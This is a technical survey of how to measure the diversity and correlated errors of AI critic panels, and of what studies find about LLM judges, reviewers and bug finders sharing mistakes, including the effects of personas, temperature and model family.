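A and B, with a phi of 0.36, count as 1.47 votes. If every pair of critics had the same correlation, three critics would count as 1.75 votes, five as 2.06 and nine as 2.34. As k grows, the total approaches a limit of 1/φ, here 2.81. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, counted as about two votes. A negative correlation raises the total above the number of critics, so the two complementary critics in the earlier example, with a phi of −0.375, count as 3.2 votes.

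The Kish formula uses the average correlation between critics, which can hide a group of near-identical members. If three of four critics are exact copies and the fourth is independent of them, the formula gives 1.6 votes. As a check, Kohli also divided k, the number of critics, by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how much of the critics' variation follows a single shared pattern. This gives 1.33 for the same four critics. A gap between the two figures warns that some members are much more alike than others. Kohli's panel showed almost no gap.

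Effective votes measure how much averaging steadies a panel's errors, but they are a poor guide to whether the majority is right. The earlier shared-source and shared-hard-half panels have the same number of effective votes at every size, with a ceiling of 2.67, yet the shared-source panel becomes more accurate as it grows and the shared-hard-half panel becomes less accurate. To connect dependence with accuracy, Kohli estimated each judge's pattern of mistakes at three levels of difficulty, simulated independent votes from those patterns, and compared the simulated majority's accuracy with the real majority's. Kohli calls the real majority's shortfall the Condorcet gap. It takes more work to compute than effective votes, but developers can use it directly because it is measured in accuracy.

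Measures built from pairs of critics can be identical for panels that perform very differently. Suppose three critics each find 60 of 100 errors, and every pair misses 20 in common. In the first panel, the 20 are the same for all three pairs, and each critic misses another 20 alone. At least two critics then find 80 of the errors, and pooling also gives 80. In the second panel, each pair misses a different 20. Pooling then gives all 100 errors, but at least two critics find only 40. Every pairwise measure in the table above gives these panels identical scores, and the Kish formula gives both 2.25 votes. A developer who had checked only pairs would not know that the first panel is twice as good for voting and the second is better for pooling.

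### The participation ratio

Another way to summarise a panel is to ask how many separate patterns of error its members show. The participation ratio does this with all the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of similarities between members' errors:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average of the squared correlations. If all members make the same errors, one eigenvalue accounts for everything and the ratio is 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, the eigenvalues are equal and the ratio is k. A and B score 1.77.

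Squaring gives the formula a different meaning from Kish's, despite their similar form. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses small constructed panels to show that a higher ratio can accompany a worse result. In these examples, people split evenly between two labels on every item, and each judge picks one label. The panel does well if its average matches the even split.

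First, squaring removes the sign, so the ratio doesn't show whether errors cancel. For example, suppose two panels each have four judges in two pairs. In the first panel, the members of each pair always agree, and in the second they always give opposite labels. Both panels have a participation ratio of 2, but the first has a squared error of 0.25, while the second reproduces the human split perfectly.

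The same thing can happen without negative correlations. If four judges are two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs are uncorrelated with each other, the average correlation and the average squared correlation are both 1/3. If all four judges instead correlate at 0.5, the average correlation rises to 1/2 but the average square falls to 1/4. The participation ratio therefore rises from 2 to 2.29, even though the squared error also rises, from 0.25 to 0.3125. The Kish formula correctly gives a decrease, from 2 votes to 1.6.

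The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the critics' errors, because the similarities are scaled to remove it. If every critic's errors in a set of cost estimates became ten times as large, the ratio wouldn't change.

Li and colleagues tested the participation ratio with 32 language models, which labelled 1,000 items in each of three data sets. Each item also had 100 human labels. They drew thousands of smaller panels from the 32 models. On one data set, panels with a higher participation ratio almost always came closer to the human answers (rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 at five panel sizes). On another, the correlation was weak (0.22 to 0.42), but it rose to between 0.94 and 0.96 when they divided each panel's error by the average size of its members' errors. This suggests that the ratio predicted error poorly on that data set mostly because some diverse panels had members whose own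 answers were further from the human ones.

The choice of summary can also change the apparent size of a panel. On the first data set, the 32 models were equivalent to 1.97 votes by the Kish formula, and to 2.3 randomly chosen people by the distance between the models' averaged labels and the human distribution. Their participation ratio was 4.2. Anyone who claims that a panel is "worth four judges" needs to state which measure they used.

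### Do the measures predict a better panel?

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) tested ten diversity measures against the accuracy of groups of classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Four of the measures (Q, correlation, disagreement and double fault) are calculated for pairs of members, and the other six for the whole group. One of the six, coincident failure diversity, scores each error that at least one member makes, from 1 if only one member makes it down to 0 if all do, and averages the scores. It does give the two three-critic panels above different scores, 0.75 and 0.50. This ranks them correctly for voting but incorrectly for pooling.

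They ran four experiments:

1. They generated artificial groups of three, five or nine members, each right about 60% or 70% of the time, with roughly the same dependence between every pair. All ten measures tracked the majority's gain over the best member almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in size.
2. They listed all 563 ways in which three members could each be right on exactly 18 of 30 items, letting some pairs be more alike than others. For eight of the measures the correlation with majority accuracy fell to 0.52. It was 0.51 for Q and 0.74 for coincident failure diversity.
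3. They trained 14,700 groups of three classifiers to recognise breast cancer, giving each member different measurements of the cells. The correlations between the measures and the gain over the best member were between 0.17 and 0.38 in size, too low to be useful.
4. They built groups of nine on two further data sets by methods that vary the training data or set the classifiers at random. Across these, the average correlation between diversity and accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30.

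The average correlation between members' errors can mislead. In one group from the second experiment, it was negative, which should be ideal, but the majority was right on only 17 of the 30 items, while each member alone was right on 18. Two members were often right together, and they outvoted the third on the eight items where only it was right.

In the breast cancer experiment, groups with higher double fault, meaning more shared failures, even gained slightly more from voting, the opposite of what the measure is meant to indicate. A likely reason is that weak members share more failures and also leave more room for improvement.

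Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that there is good reason to build diverse groups but that the problem of measuring diversity was still unsolved. They recommended the Q statistic, mainly because it is easy to calculate and interpret. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten diversity measures with ten ways of combining classifiers. They found that only double fault and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread correlated reasonably well with majority voting. They weren't surprised, since both measures are indirectly tied to the group's accuracy.

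The classifiers in these tests were simple, and voting helped little on the breast cancer data. In 2026, Kim repeated the tests with language models, using five measures on three sets of questions with 20 to 30 models each, and found the same problem more clearly. The share of items that two models do not both get right, which Kim calls strict diversity, correlated almost perfectly with the models' average error rate (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), so choosing the panel with the highest score would mean choosing the weakest models.

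Weak members also distorted the link between diversity and the gain from voting. Groups of three whose members disagreed more did worse relative to their best member, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.69, and groups with more similar sets of errors appeared to do better. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best member and the average member, disagreement had a modest positive correlation with gain on two of the three sets (0.29 and 0.25). Double fault correlated negatively with gain on all three (−0.18 to −0.52), although the result on the weakest set could be chance.

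Part of that last result is arithmetic. For three members,

gain over the best member = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

where B is the best member's accuracy, D the average double fault, and F the share of items that all three get wrong. With B and F fixed, a higher double fault must lower the gain. Once Kim took all three members' accuracies into account, none of the five measures did much to improve predictions on new items.

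A diversity score therefore seems to be a poor target. A developer who has an answer key can calculate a panel's coverage or majority accuracy directly, without a proxy. Diversity scores are more useful for explaining why a panel performs worse than expected, or for comparing candidates that are about equally good.

### Work without an answer key

Without a list of planted errors, an agent can still compare what its critics report.

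If the critics give verdicts on a fixed list of items, the agent can calculate how often two of them disagree. When two critics give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so by Kim's identity their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Two critics that disagree on 30% of items must be wrong on at least 15% on average. Their disagreement rate doesn't set a similar upper limit, because both may be wrong on any number of the items where they agree.

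For lists of findings, one measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct findings. For A and B, it is 50/80, or 0.625. But false alarms can lower the overlap and make a pair look more diverse. If A and B each added ten false alarms that the other didn't raise, it would drop to 0.50. Randomness can also make two runs of one model look like two different critics. Snyk (2026), which sells code-scanning tools, ran Claude five times over the same code with the same instructions. Of the 161 findings that Snyk's own scanner had not reported, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. A sensible check is to run each critic several times and see whether two different critics overlap less than two runs of the same critic.

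### Distances between texts

A developer can also compare embeddings of the critics' personas or of the critiques they write. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average distance between the embeddings then measures the panel's diversity.

An average can overlook duplicates here as well. Suppose three personas have similarities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. Their average is 0.45, lower than that of three personas that are all 0.5 alike, although two of them are nearly the same. The determinant of the similarity matrix avoids this. For three texts with similarities x, y and z, it is

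1 + 2xyz − x² − y² − z²

The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the three embeddings span, and it is zero if any two are identical. It is 0.09 for the first set and 0.50 for the second, so the second set, which has no near-duplicates, scores higher. Researchers have also used determinants to choose personas.

Both measures capture differences in wording and topic. A "security engineer" and a "tax lawyer" have very different descriptions, but if the same model plays both, they may miss the same errors. Embedding the critiques is probably better because it compares what the critics produced. But the same finding phrased two ways still adds some measured diversity, and an irrelevant critique adds a lot.

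### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between critics to estimate how many errors none of them found. Ecologists developed the idea for counting animals: catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many of those already carry a mark. With n₁ findings from one critic, n₂ from another and m in common, the basic estimate, known as Lincoln–Petersen, is

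estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

B found 50 of the 70 errors that A found, or 71%. If B finds 71% of all errors and it found 60, there are 84 in total. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, corrects for small counts and also gives 84. Since A and B found 80 errors between them, an agent would conclude that only four are left, when there are actually 20.

The estimate is too low because the critics' errors are correlated. B found 71% of the errors A found but only 10 of the 30 A missed. The errors A found were easier, so B's success rate on them overstates its rate on all errors. With complementary critics, the estimate is too high. The earlier pair, who each find 60 errors and together find 93, have 27 findings in common, which gives an estimate of 133. The method therefore makes redundant panels look more thorough than they are and good panels look less thorough.

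False alarms push the estimate up, since they add to each critic's total but rarely to the overlap. If A and B each raised ten separate false alarms, the estimate would be 80 × 70 / 50, or 112. With six each it would be about 100, which is correct only by accident. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that ecologists have the same problem when a laboratory error in reading an animal's DNA creates a "ghost" that is never caught again. Stephen Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspection in 1992, treating each inspector's findings as a capture. They tried it on 13 review sessions in which the true number of defects was unknown, so they couldn't check whether the estimates were right.

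Later models relax the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions in which bugs differ in how hard they are to find, testers differ in skill, or both. These models need several critics, and they still have to assume something about the errors that nobody found, because there is no data on them.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem with a known answer, counting an agent's actions from several incomplete logs. When the logs included a record of the system's final state, which fails for different reasons than activity logs do, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. With only two activity logs, which the experiment caused to fail at the same time, it contained the true count in 10 of the 277. In a separate simulation, the share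 of intervals containing the true count fell to 19% when losses were somewhat more common among actions the final state couldn't show. The intervals barely widened, and nothing in the output indicated the problem.

Imprecise matching of records also made the results worse, which suggests a problem for free-text findings, where someone has to decide whether two critics have described the same error. Theodoro's results suggest adding a different kind of critic, such as a test suite, before trusting any estimate. With ordinary AI critics, and after someone has removed the false alarms, a high estimate of the remaining errors is a good reason to keep reviewing, but a low estimate is not a reason to stop.

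### Which measure suits which use

The values in the table are for A and B.

| Measure | Value | Voting | Pooling | No answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.30 | Only among equally accurate critics | Only among equally accurate critics | Yes, for verdicts on fixed items |
| Double fault | 0.20 | Useful, together with the share that all members miss | Best for two critics; for more, use coverage | No |
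| Yule's Q | 0.67 | Rough check for dependence | Flags a critic that adds nothing | No |
| Phi and Kish votes | 0.36; 1.47 votes | Good summary of redundancy, but doesn't predict accuracy | Poor | No |
| Error consistency | 0.35 | Good for right-or-wrong answers | Poor | No |
| CAPA | 0.35 with two options | Good for multiple-choice answers | Poor | No; the chance term needs the key |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | Only beside members' accuracy and the signs of the correlations | Poor | No |
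| Jaccard overlap of findings | 0.625 | Poor | Only beside coverage and false alarms | Yes, compared with repeated runs of one critic |
| Embedding distance or determinant | – | Poor | Screens out near-duplicates | Yes, as a first filter |
| Capture–recapture | 84 errors | Not applicable | Estimates what is left to find | Yes, as a reason to continue but not to stop |

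## How alike are today's AI critics?

Models from different developers make the same mistakes far more often than independent reviewers would. Most of the evidence comes from tests with fixed answers, where shared mistakes are easy to spot. Fewer studies compare models' written findings, which matter more for reviewing an agent's work.

### Nine judges and a hundred people

Kohli tested nine models, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs from a collection called MNLI. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct answer.

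Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one pair if their errors had been independent.

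Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for split ones. Unanimity is therefore some evidence that a verdict is right, but much weaker evidence than it seems. The judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If they had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Kohli simulated independent votes with three levels of difficulty, set by how much the human labellers disagreed. The simulated majority was right 94.0% of the time, 22 points more than the real majority. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of that gap to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. However, a pair that people find easy may still be hard for every model. The simulation counts that as dependence between the judges, though the effect on the panel's accuracy is the same whichever the cause.

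Kohli repeated the test on three more collections. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two AI answers.

| Test | Effective votes, nine models | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes, human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
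| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 4.03 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | – |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the result on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes. The best judge beat the panel on three of the four tests, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which judge that was.

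People look about twice as independent as models in these figures, but the human figures are rough estimates, because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled human answers and treated the labellers as interchangeable. The comparison also favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so at most half of them can be wrong on a question with two options, while all nine models can be. But ambiguous items don't explain the models' result, since the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

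In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt had only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt.

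### What predicts shared mistakes?

Nine models are too few to show what makes two of them alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350, mostly using public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

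Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. By the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 5.0 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. On Helm, picking two strong models therefore raises this agreement by much more than picking different developers lowers it.

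These characteristics explain only part of the pattern, and models from different developers can still closely resemble each other. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

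Model family has a similarly modest effect among newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of tests, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Repeated answers from the best model were much more alike, with an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. Panels of three of those six models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best model.

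A lower error correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

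Suppose two critics each accept 30% of false claims. The share that both accept is 16.6% if their correlation is 0.36 and 14.5% if it is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each critic accepts only 25% of false claims, the share falls to 13.0%. In this example, making each critic five points more accurate on false claims helps more than lowering the correlation by choosing critics from different families.

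### Are all of these errors really shared failings?

Two models can agree on a wrong answer without being especially alike, for example because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Neither the comparison with random choice nor CAPA accounts for this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for it with 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers would match even if the two models weren't especially alike.

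Pairs of models still differed after this correction. Tieman and Markou had also collected the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compressed together than apart, which reflects how much structure the texts share. Pairs whose texts shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, though the link was modest (average correlation −0.22). Once they accounted for this measure, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers.

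Mistakes in the answer key are another problem, because two models that both answer correctly then appear to share an error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports such mistakes in MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests that Goel and colleagues used for their trend. If the key to a 100-question test has three wrong answers, they account for about three of the 50 apparent errors of a model that scores 50%, but three of the ten apparent errors of one that scores 90%. Wrong keys could therefore explain part of the trend for better models to make more similar mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

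### Critics that resemble the author model

A critic's similarity to the author model matters as much as its similarity to other critics. Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity to a model makes a judge more lenient toward it, using nine judges and 39 other models. The models answered 8,707 questions in their own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

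All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the marked models, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen).

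The experiment doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher marks, since the researchers couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. The link was weaker for larger judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. Scores were too high for models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and too low for stronger ones.

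### Open-ended answers

A critic reviewing a plan or a program has no list of options to choose from. Chen tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed them, every model failed on ten of the questions (12.7%). When dozens of models choose from a list, at least one is likely to guess right, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer.

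All 67 models in Chen's largest pool, which came from 21 developers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have solved those problems. Those 17 shared failures were about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

Different AI models also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier work in which the correlation for human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3. The two figures are hard to compare because the people answered different questions. Unlikely events may also account for part of the 0.77, since all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when one happens.

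Critics also have to decide what is worth mentioning, and models may have similar preferences about that. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the choices of models and human readers on a task with no correct answer. The models agreed with each other several times more than with the readers.

### Do critics report the same findings?

Two critics can reject the same paper for entirely different reasons, so similar verdicts don't imply similar findings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares the individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews came from the journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and code, and could make up to five criticisms per paper.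 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of the criticisms.

Two criticisms counted as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify the 65,704 pairs. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set, and they corrected their estimates for its known error rates. Pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for one human and one AI reviewer.

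The sixfold gap between AI and human reviewers overstates the difference, because shorter lists raise the percentage of matching pairs. Two identical lists of four criticisms produce 16 pairs, of which four match, or 25%. Two identical lists of nine produce 81 pairs and nine matches, or 11%. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human ones 8.8. Multiplying each percentage by the average list length gives the average number of matches a criticism has in another review, which is roughly 0.9 between AIs and 0.3 between humans. By this rough estimate, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the human ones. The five-item limit may also have pushed the AI reviewers towards the same major points.

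One AI reviewer made 26.9% of the criticisms that a given human made, about the same as another human would (25.8%). All three AI reviewers together made 46.3%. Three independent reviewers who each made 26.9% would together have made about 61%. Two would have made 47%, so the three AI reviewers covered human criticisms about as well as two independent ones. They commented on the same part of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, so they were better at finding where to look than at making the same criticism.

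About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26.0%) matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for AI criticisms that did match, though they less often considered the unmatched ones highly significant. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in new and mostly valid points, while adding a third AI reviewer to an AI panel contributes much less.

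The overlap depends on the field and on how much a reviewer writes. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model covered 52% of the pooled human concerns about papers from a machine-learning conference, but 33% for papers from *Nature Communications*. Another human reviewer covered 27% and 14%, respectively. The GPT model's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews, which probably explains much of its lead.

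### Searching for errors

Peer reviewers also raise matters of taste, so tests with known errors give a clearer comparison. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model found 64 of 150 known errors (42.7%). Replacing one of them with a review by a GPT model raised that to 85 (56.7%). Both models found 35 of those 85 errors, a Jaccard overlap of 41%. These counts imply that two reviewers with the same individual success rates would have found at least 64% of the errors if they had found them independently of each other.

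Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, the harder task of finding bugs anywhere in 20 open-source programs. No configuration found more than 20.8% of the 2,457 bugs that the programs' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months.

The models tended to find the same bugs. The researchers counted how many of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs found each bug. Other models found 87% of the bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those it never found. If they had picked bugs at random within each type, they would have found 12% to 17% in both groups. Part of this overlap is because some bugs are easier to find than others, but whatever the cause, a developer who adds a second model will catch few of the bugs that Luna always misses.

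The models also looked for similar kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of their findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle input that the code should have supported made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Checks by other models, which largely agreed with a human grader, confirmed about 85% of the findings as real bugs, so false alarms don't explain the mismatch. But maintainers may simply fix what users complain about, so the mismatch doesn't show that they would have missed the other bugs in a review.

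Two runs of the same model also differ. On average, only 57% of the findings from one Luna run appeared in another, compared with 63% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Combining five Muse Spark runs raised the share of maintainers' bugs found from 15.9% to 26.7%, more than any single run of any model. Random variation between runs may therefore partly explain why the overlap between two different models is only 41%.

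Critics that work by different methods may differ more than critics that run on different models. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks reasoning one step at a time with two judges that assess a solution as a whole. Their approvals were about equally reliable, but the three made mistakes on largely different problems. A majority vote among them approved more solutions than any one method did, and a higher share of those it approved were correct. At least one of the three made a mistake on only 15 problems, so the result is tentative.

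## What makes critics differ: roles, information or models?

A developer who wants a second critic to catch what the first one misses can change several things about it. The easiest is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word. Adding a persona takes an extra line or two in the prompt, and a fresh context takes a new session. Giving critics different evidence, or tools such as a test runner, takes some engineering. Using a model from another developer requires a second supplier and sometimes costs much more. In the experiments so far, changing the temperature or the persona has done little to make critics miss different errors.

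### Temperature

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether variety helps groups of small open models, using 23 models from 11 families with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In one test, each model answered every question 9, 15 or 21 times, and a majority vote picked the answer. Varying the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 across runs, instead of keeping it fixed, lowered average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

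*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) measured the errors directly. Copies of Qwen-2.5-32B played medical specialists and listed possible diagnoses for written cases.

| What differed between two copies | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.690 |
| Temperature | 0.677 |
| Persona | 0.648 |
| Both | 0.652 |

By the Kish formula, five identical copies carry as much information as 1.33 independent votes. Varying the temperature raises that to 1.35, and varying the persona to 1.39. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the correlation between identical copies was estimated from only seven pairs and its 95% interval, 0.645 to 0.737, includes the correlations for all the other panels.

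Copies of a model already vary from run to run at the same temperature. Mixing temperatures only changes how a developer samples from that model, so the critics will probably still miss an error that the model almost never detects.

### Personas

The largest experiment on personas is also by Ferreira and colleagues. They used 50 eccentric personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and gave three copies of a model one persona each. The copies answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own twice before a vote. For each model, the researchers used a determinant to score each of the 19,600 possible trios for variety. They picked 11 trios, ranging from the most redundant to the most varied, and compared them with three copies without personas.

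| Questions | Accuracy without personas | Change with the most redundant trio | Change with the most varied trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.2% | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Academic subjects | 76.5% | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Common sense | 78.3% | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |

Using three near-identical personas lowered scores by four to seven points. More varied personas reduced the loss, but even the most varied trios scored lower on average than copies with no personas.

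Trios higher up the ladder did not disagree more in their first answers. The average correlation between a trio's place on the ladder and its disagreement was −0.01, which is evidence against the idea that variety worked by making the copies think differently. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that similar personas push all three copies towards the same mistakes, while varied ones at least push them towards different mistakes. But that would also seem to predict more disagreement, so it is still unclear why variety helped.

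The penalty may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, since it was smaller for the more capable models in the experiment. On two sets of questions, the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, did better with varied personas than a vote among an equal number of plain answers. The copies were also solving problems instead of reviewing work, and nobody had chosen the personas to suit the questions.

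In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving reviewers personas. An author model answered a question, and reviewers separately accepted or rejected the answer and gave reasons. Another model merged the reviews and told the author model what to fix. They tested five models on three sets of questions, with and without instructions that made some reviewers conservative and others aggressive. The personas lowered final accuracy in 11 of the 15 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and raised it in three. The average change was −1.1 points. Each score averages three runs of 100 questions, so many individual differences could be due to chance.

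Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Reviews from copies of one model already varied at random, and the personas added little to that variation. Aggressive reviewers also criticised correct answers, which sometimes confused the merging model and led the author model to change them. These personas changed how harshly a critic judged but not what it looked for, so catching more errors was always likely to mean more false alarms.

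Personas with different concerns did no better in a study by Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. The researchers took six real applications to EPSRC, a British research funder, and made 42 kinds of damaging change to them, such as inflating the budget or removing key staff. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, then reviewed the altered applications in three ways:

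- In a single pass, it read the whole application and wrote one review.
- As a council, it played a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a technology evangelist, a methodological sceptic and an "impact champion". Each wrote a review and ranked the others' reviews without knowing who wrote them, and a chair combined the results.
- Section by section, it reviewed four groups of related sections separately.

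| Method | Average detection score | Reliability of the overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Council of five personas | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Section by section | 0.29 | 0.50 |

A review scored 1 if it criticised the planted flaw, 0.5 if it did so partly and 0 if it missed the flaw. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that came from real differences between applications rather than differences between repeated reviews of the same application.

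The council cost far more than the single pass and found no more flaws. Its members may have noticed flaws that never reached the final review, because the chair gave less weight to unusual comments. But dividing up the text worked much better than dividing up the roles. The full prompt often exceeded 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a model that reads only the budget and its supporting sections has less to overlook. The section-by-section method also gave marks about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale, so part of its lead may come from being more critical overall. The study is exploratory because it used six applications from one university department and one small model.

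The best evidence for personas comes from a literary task. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) asked three open models which of two stories was more like a third. The models played 31 personas, of which 18 were "practitioners" with a professional approach to texts, such as a postcolonial critic or a computational narratologist, and 13 were "lay people", such as a taxi driver and a football player.

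| | Practitioners | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Average correlation between errors | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Both members of a pair wrong | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 76.0% | 75.3% |

The practitioners were slightly worse than the lay people individually, but their errors were less correlated and their majority vote was slightly better. By the Kish formula, 13 practitioners are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes and 13 lay people to 2.0. The lower correlation is more convincing than the better majority vote. When the researchers drew 13 practitioners at random to make the groups equal, the practitioners' majority vote averaged 75.8%, half a point above the lay people's, a difference of one item in a set of 200.

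The table compares two kinds of persona with each other, so it doesn't show that either kind beats the same number of plain runs. Picking the best personas didn't help. The best group of eight scored 82.0% on the 200 items used to find it, but 70.5% on 400 new items, where a vote among all the personas scored 70.3%.

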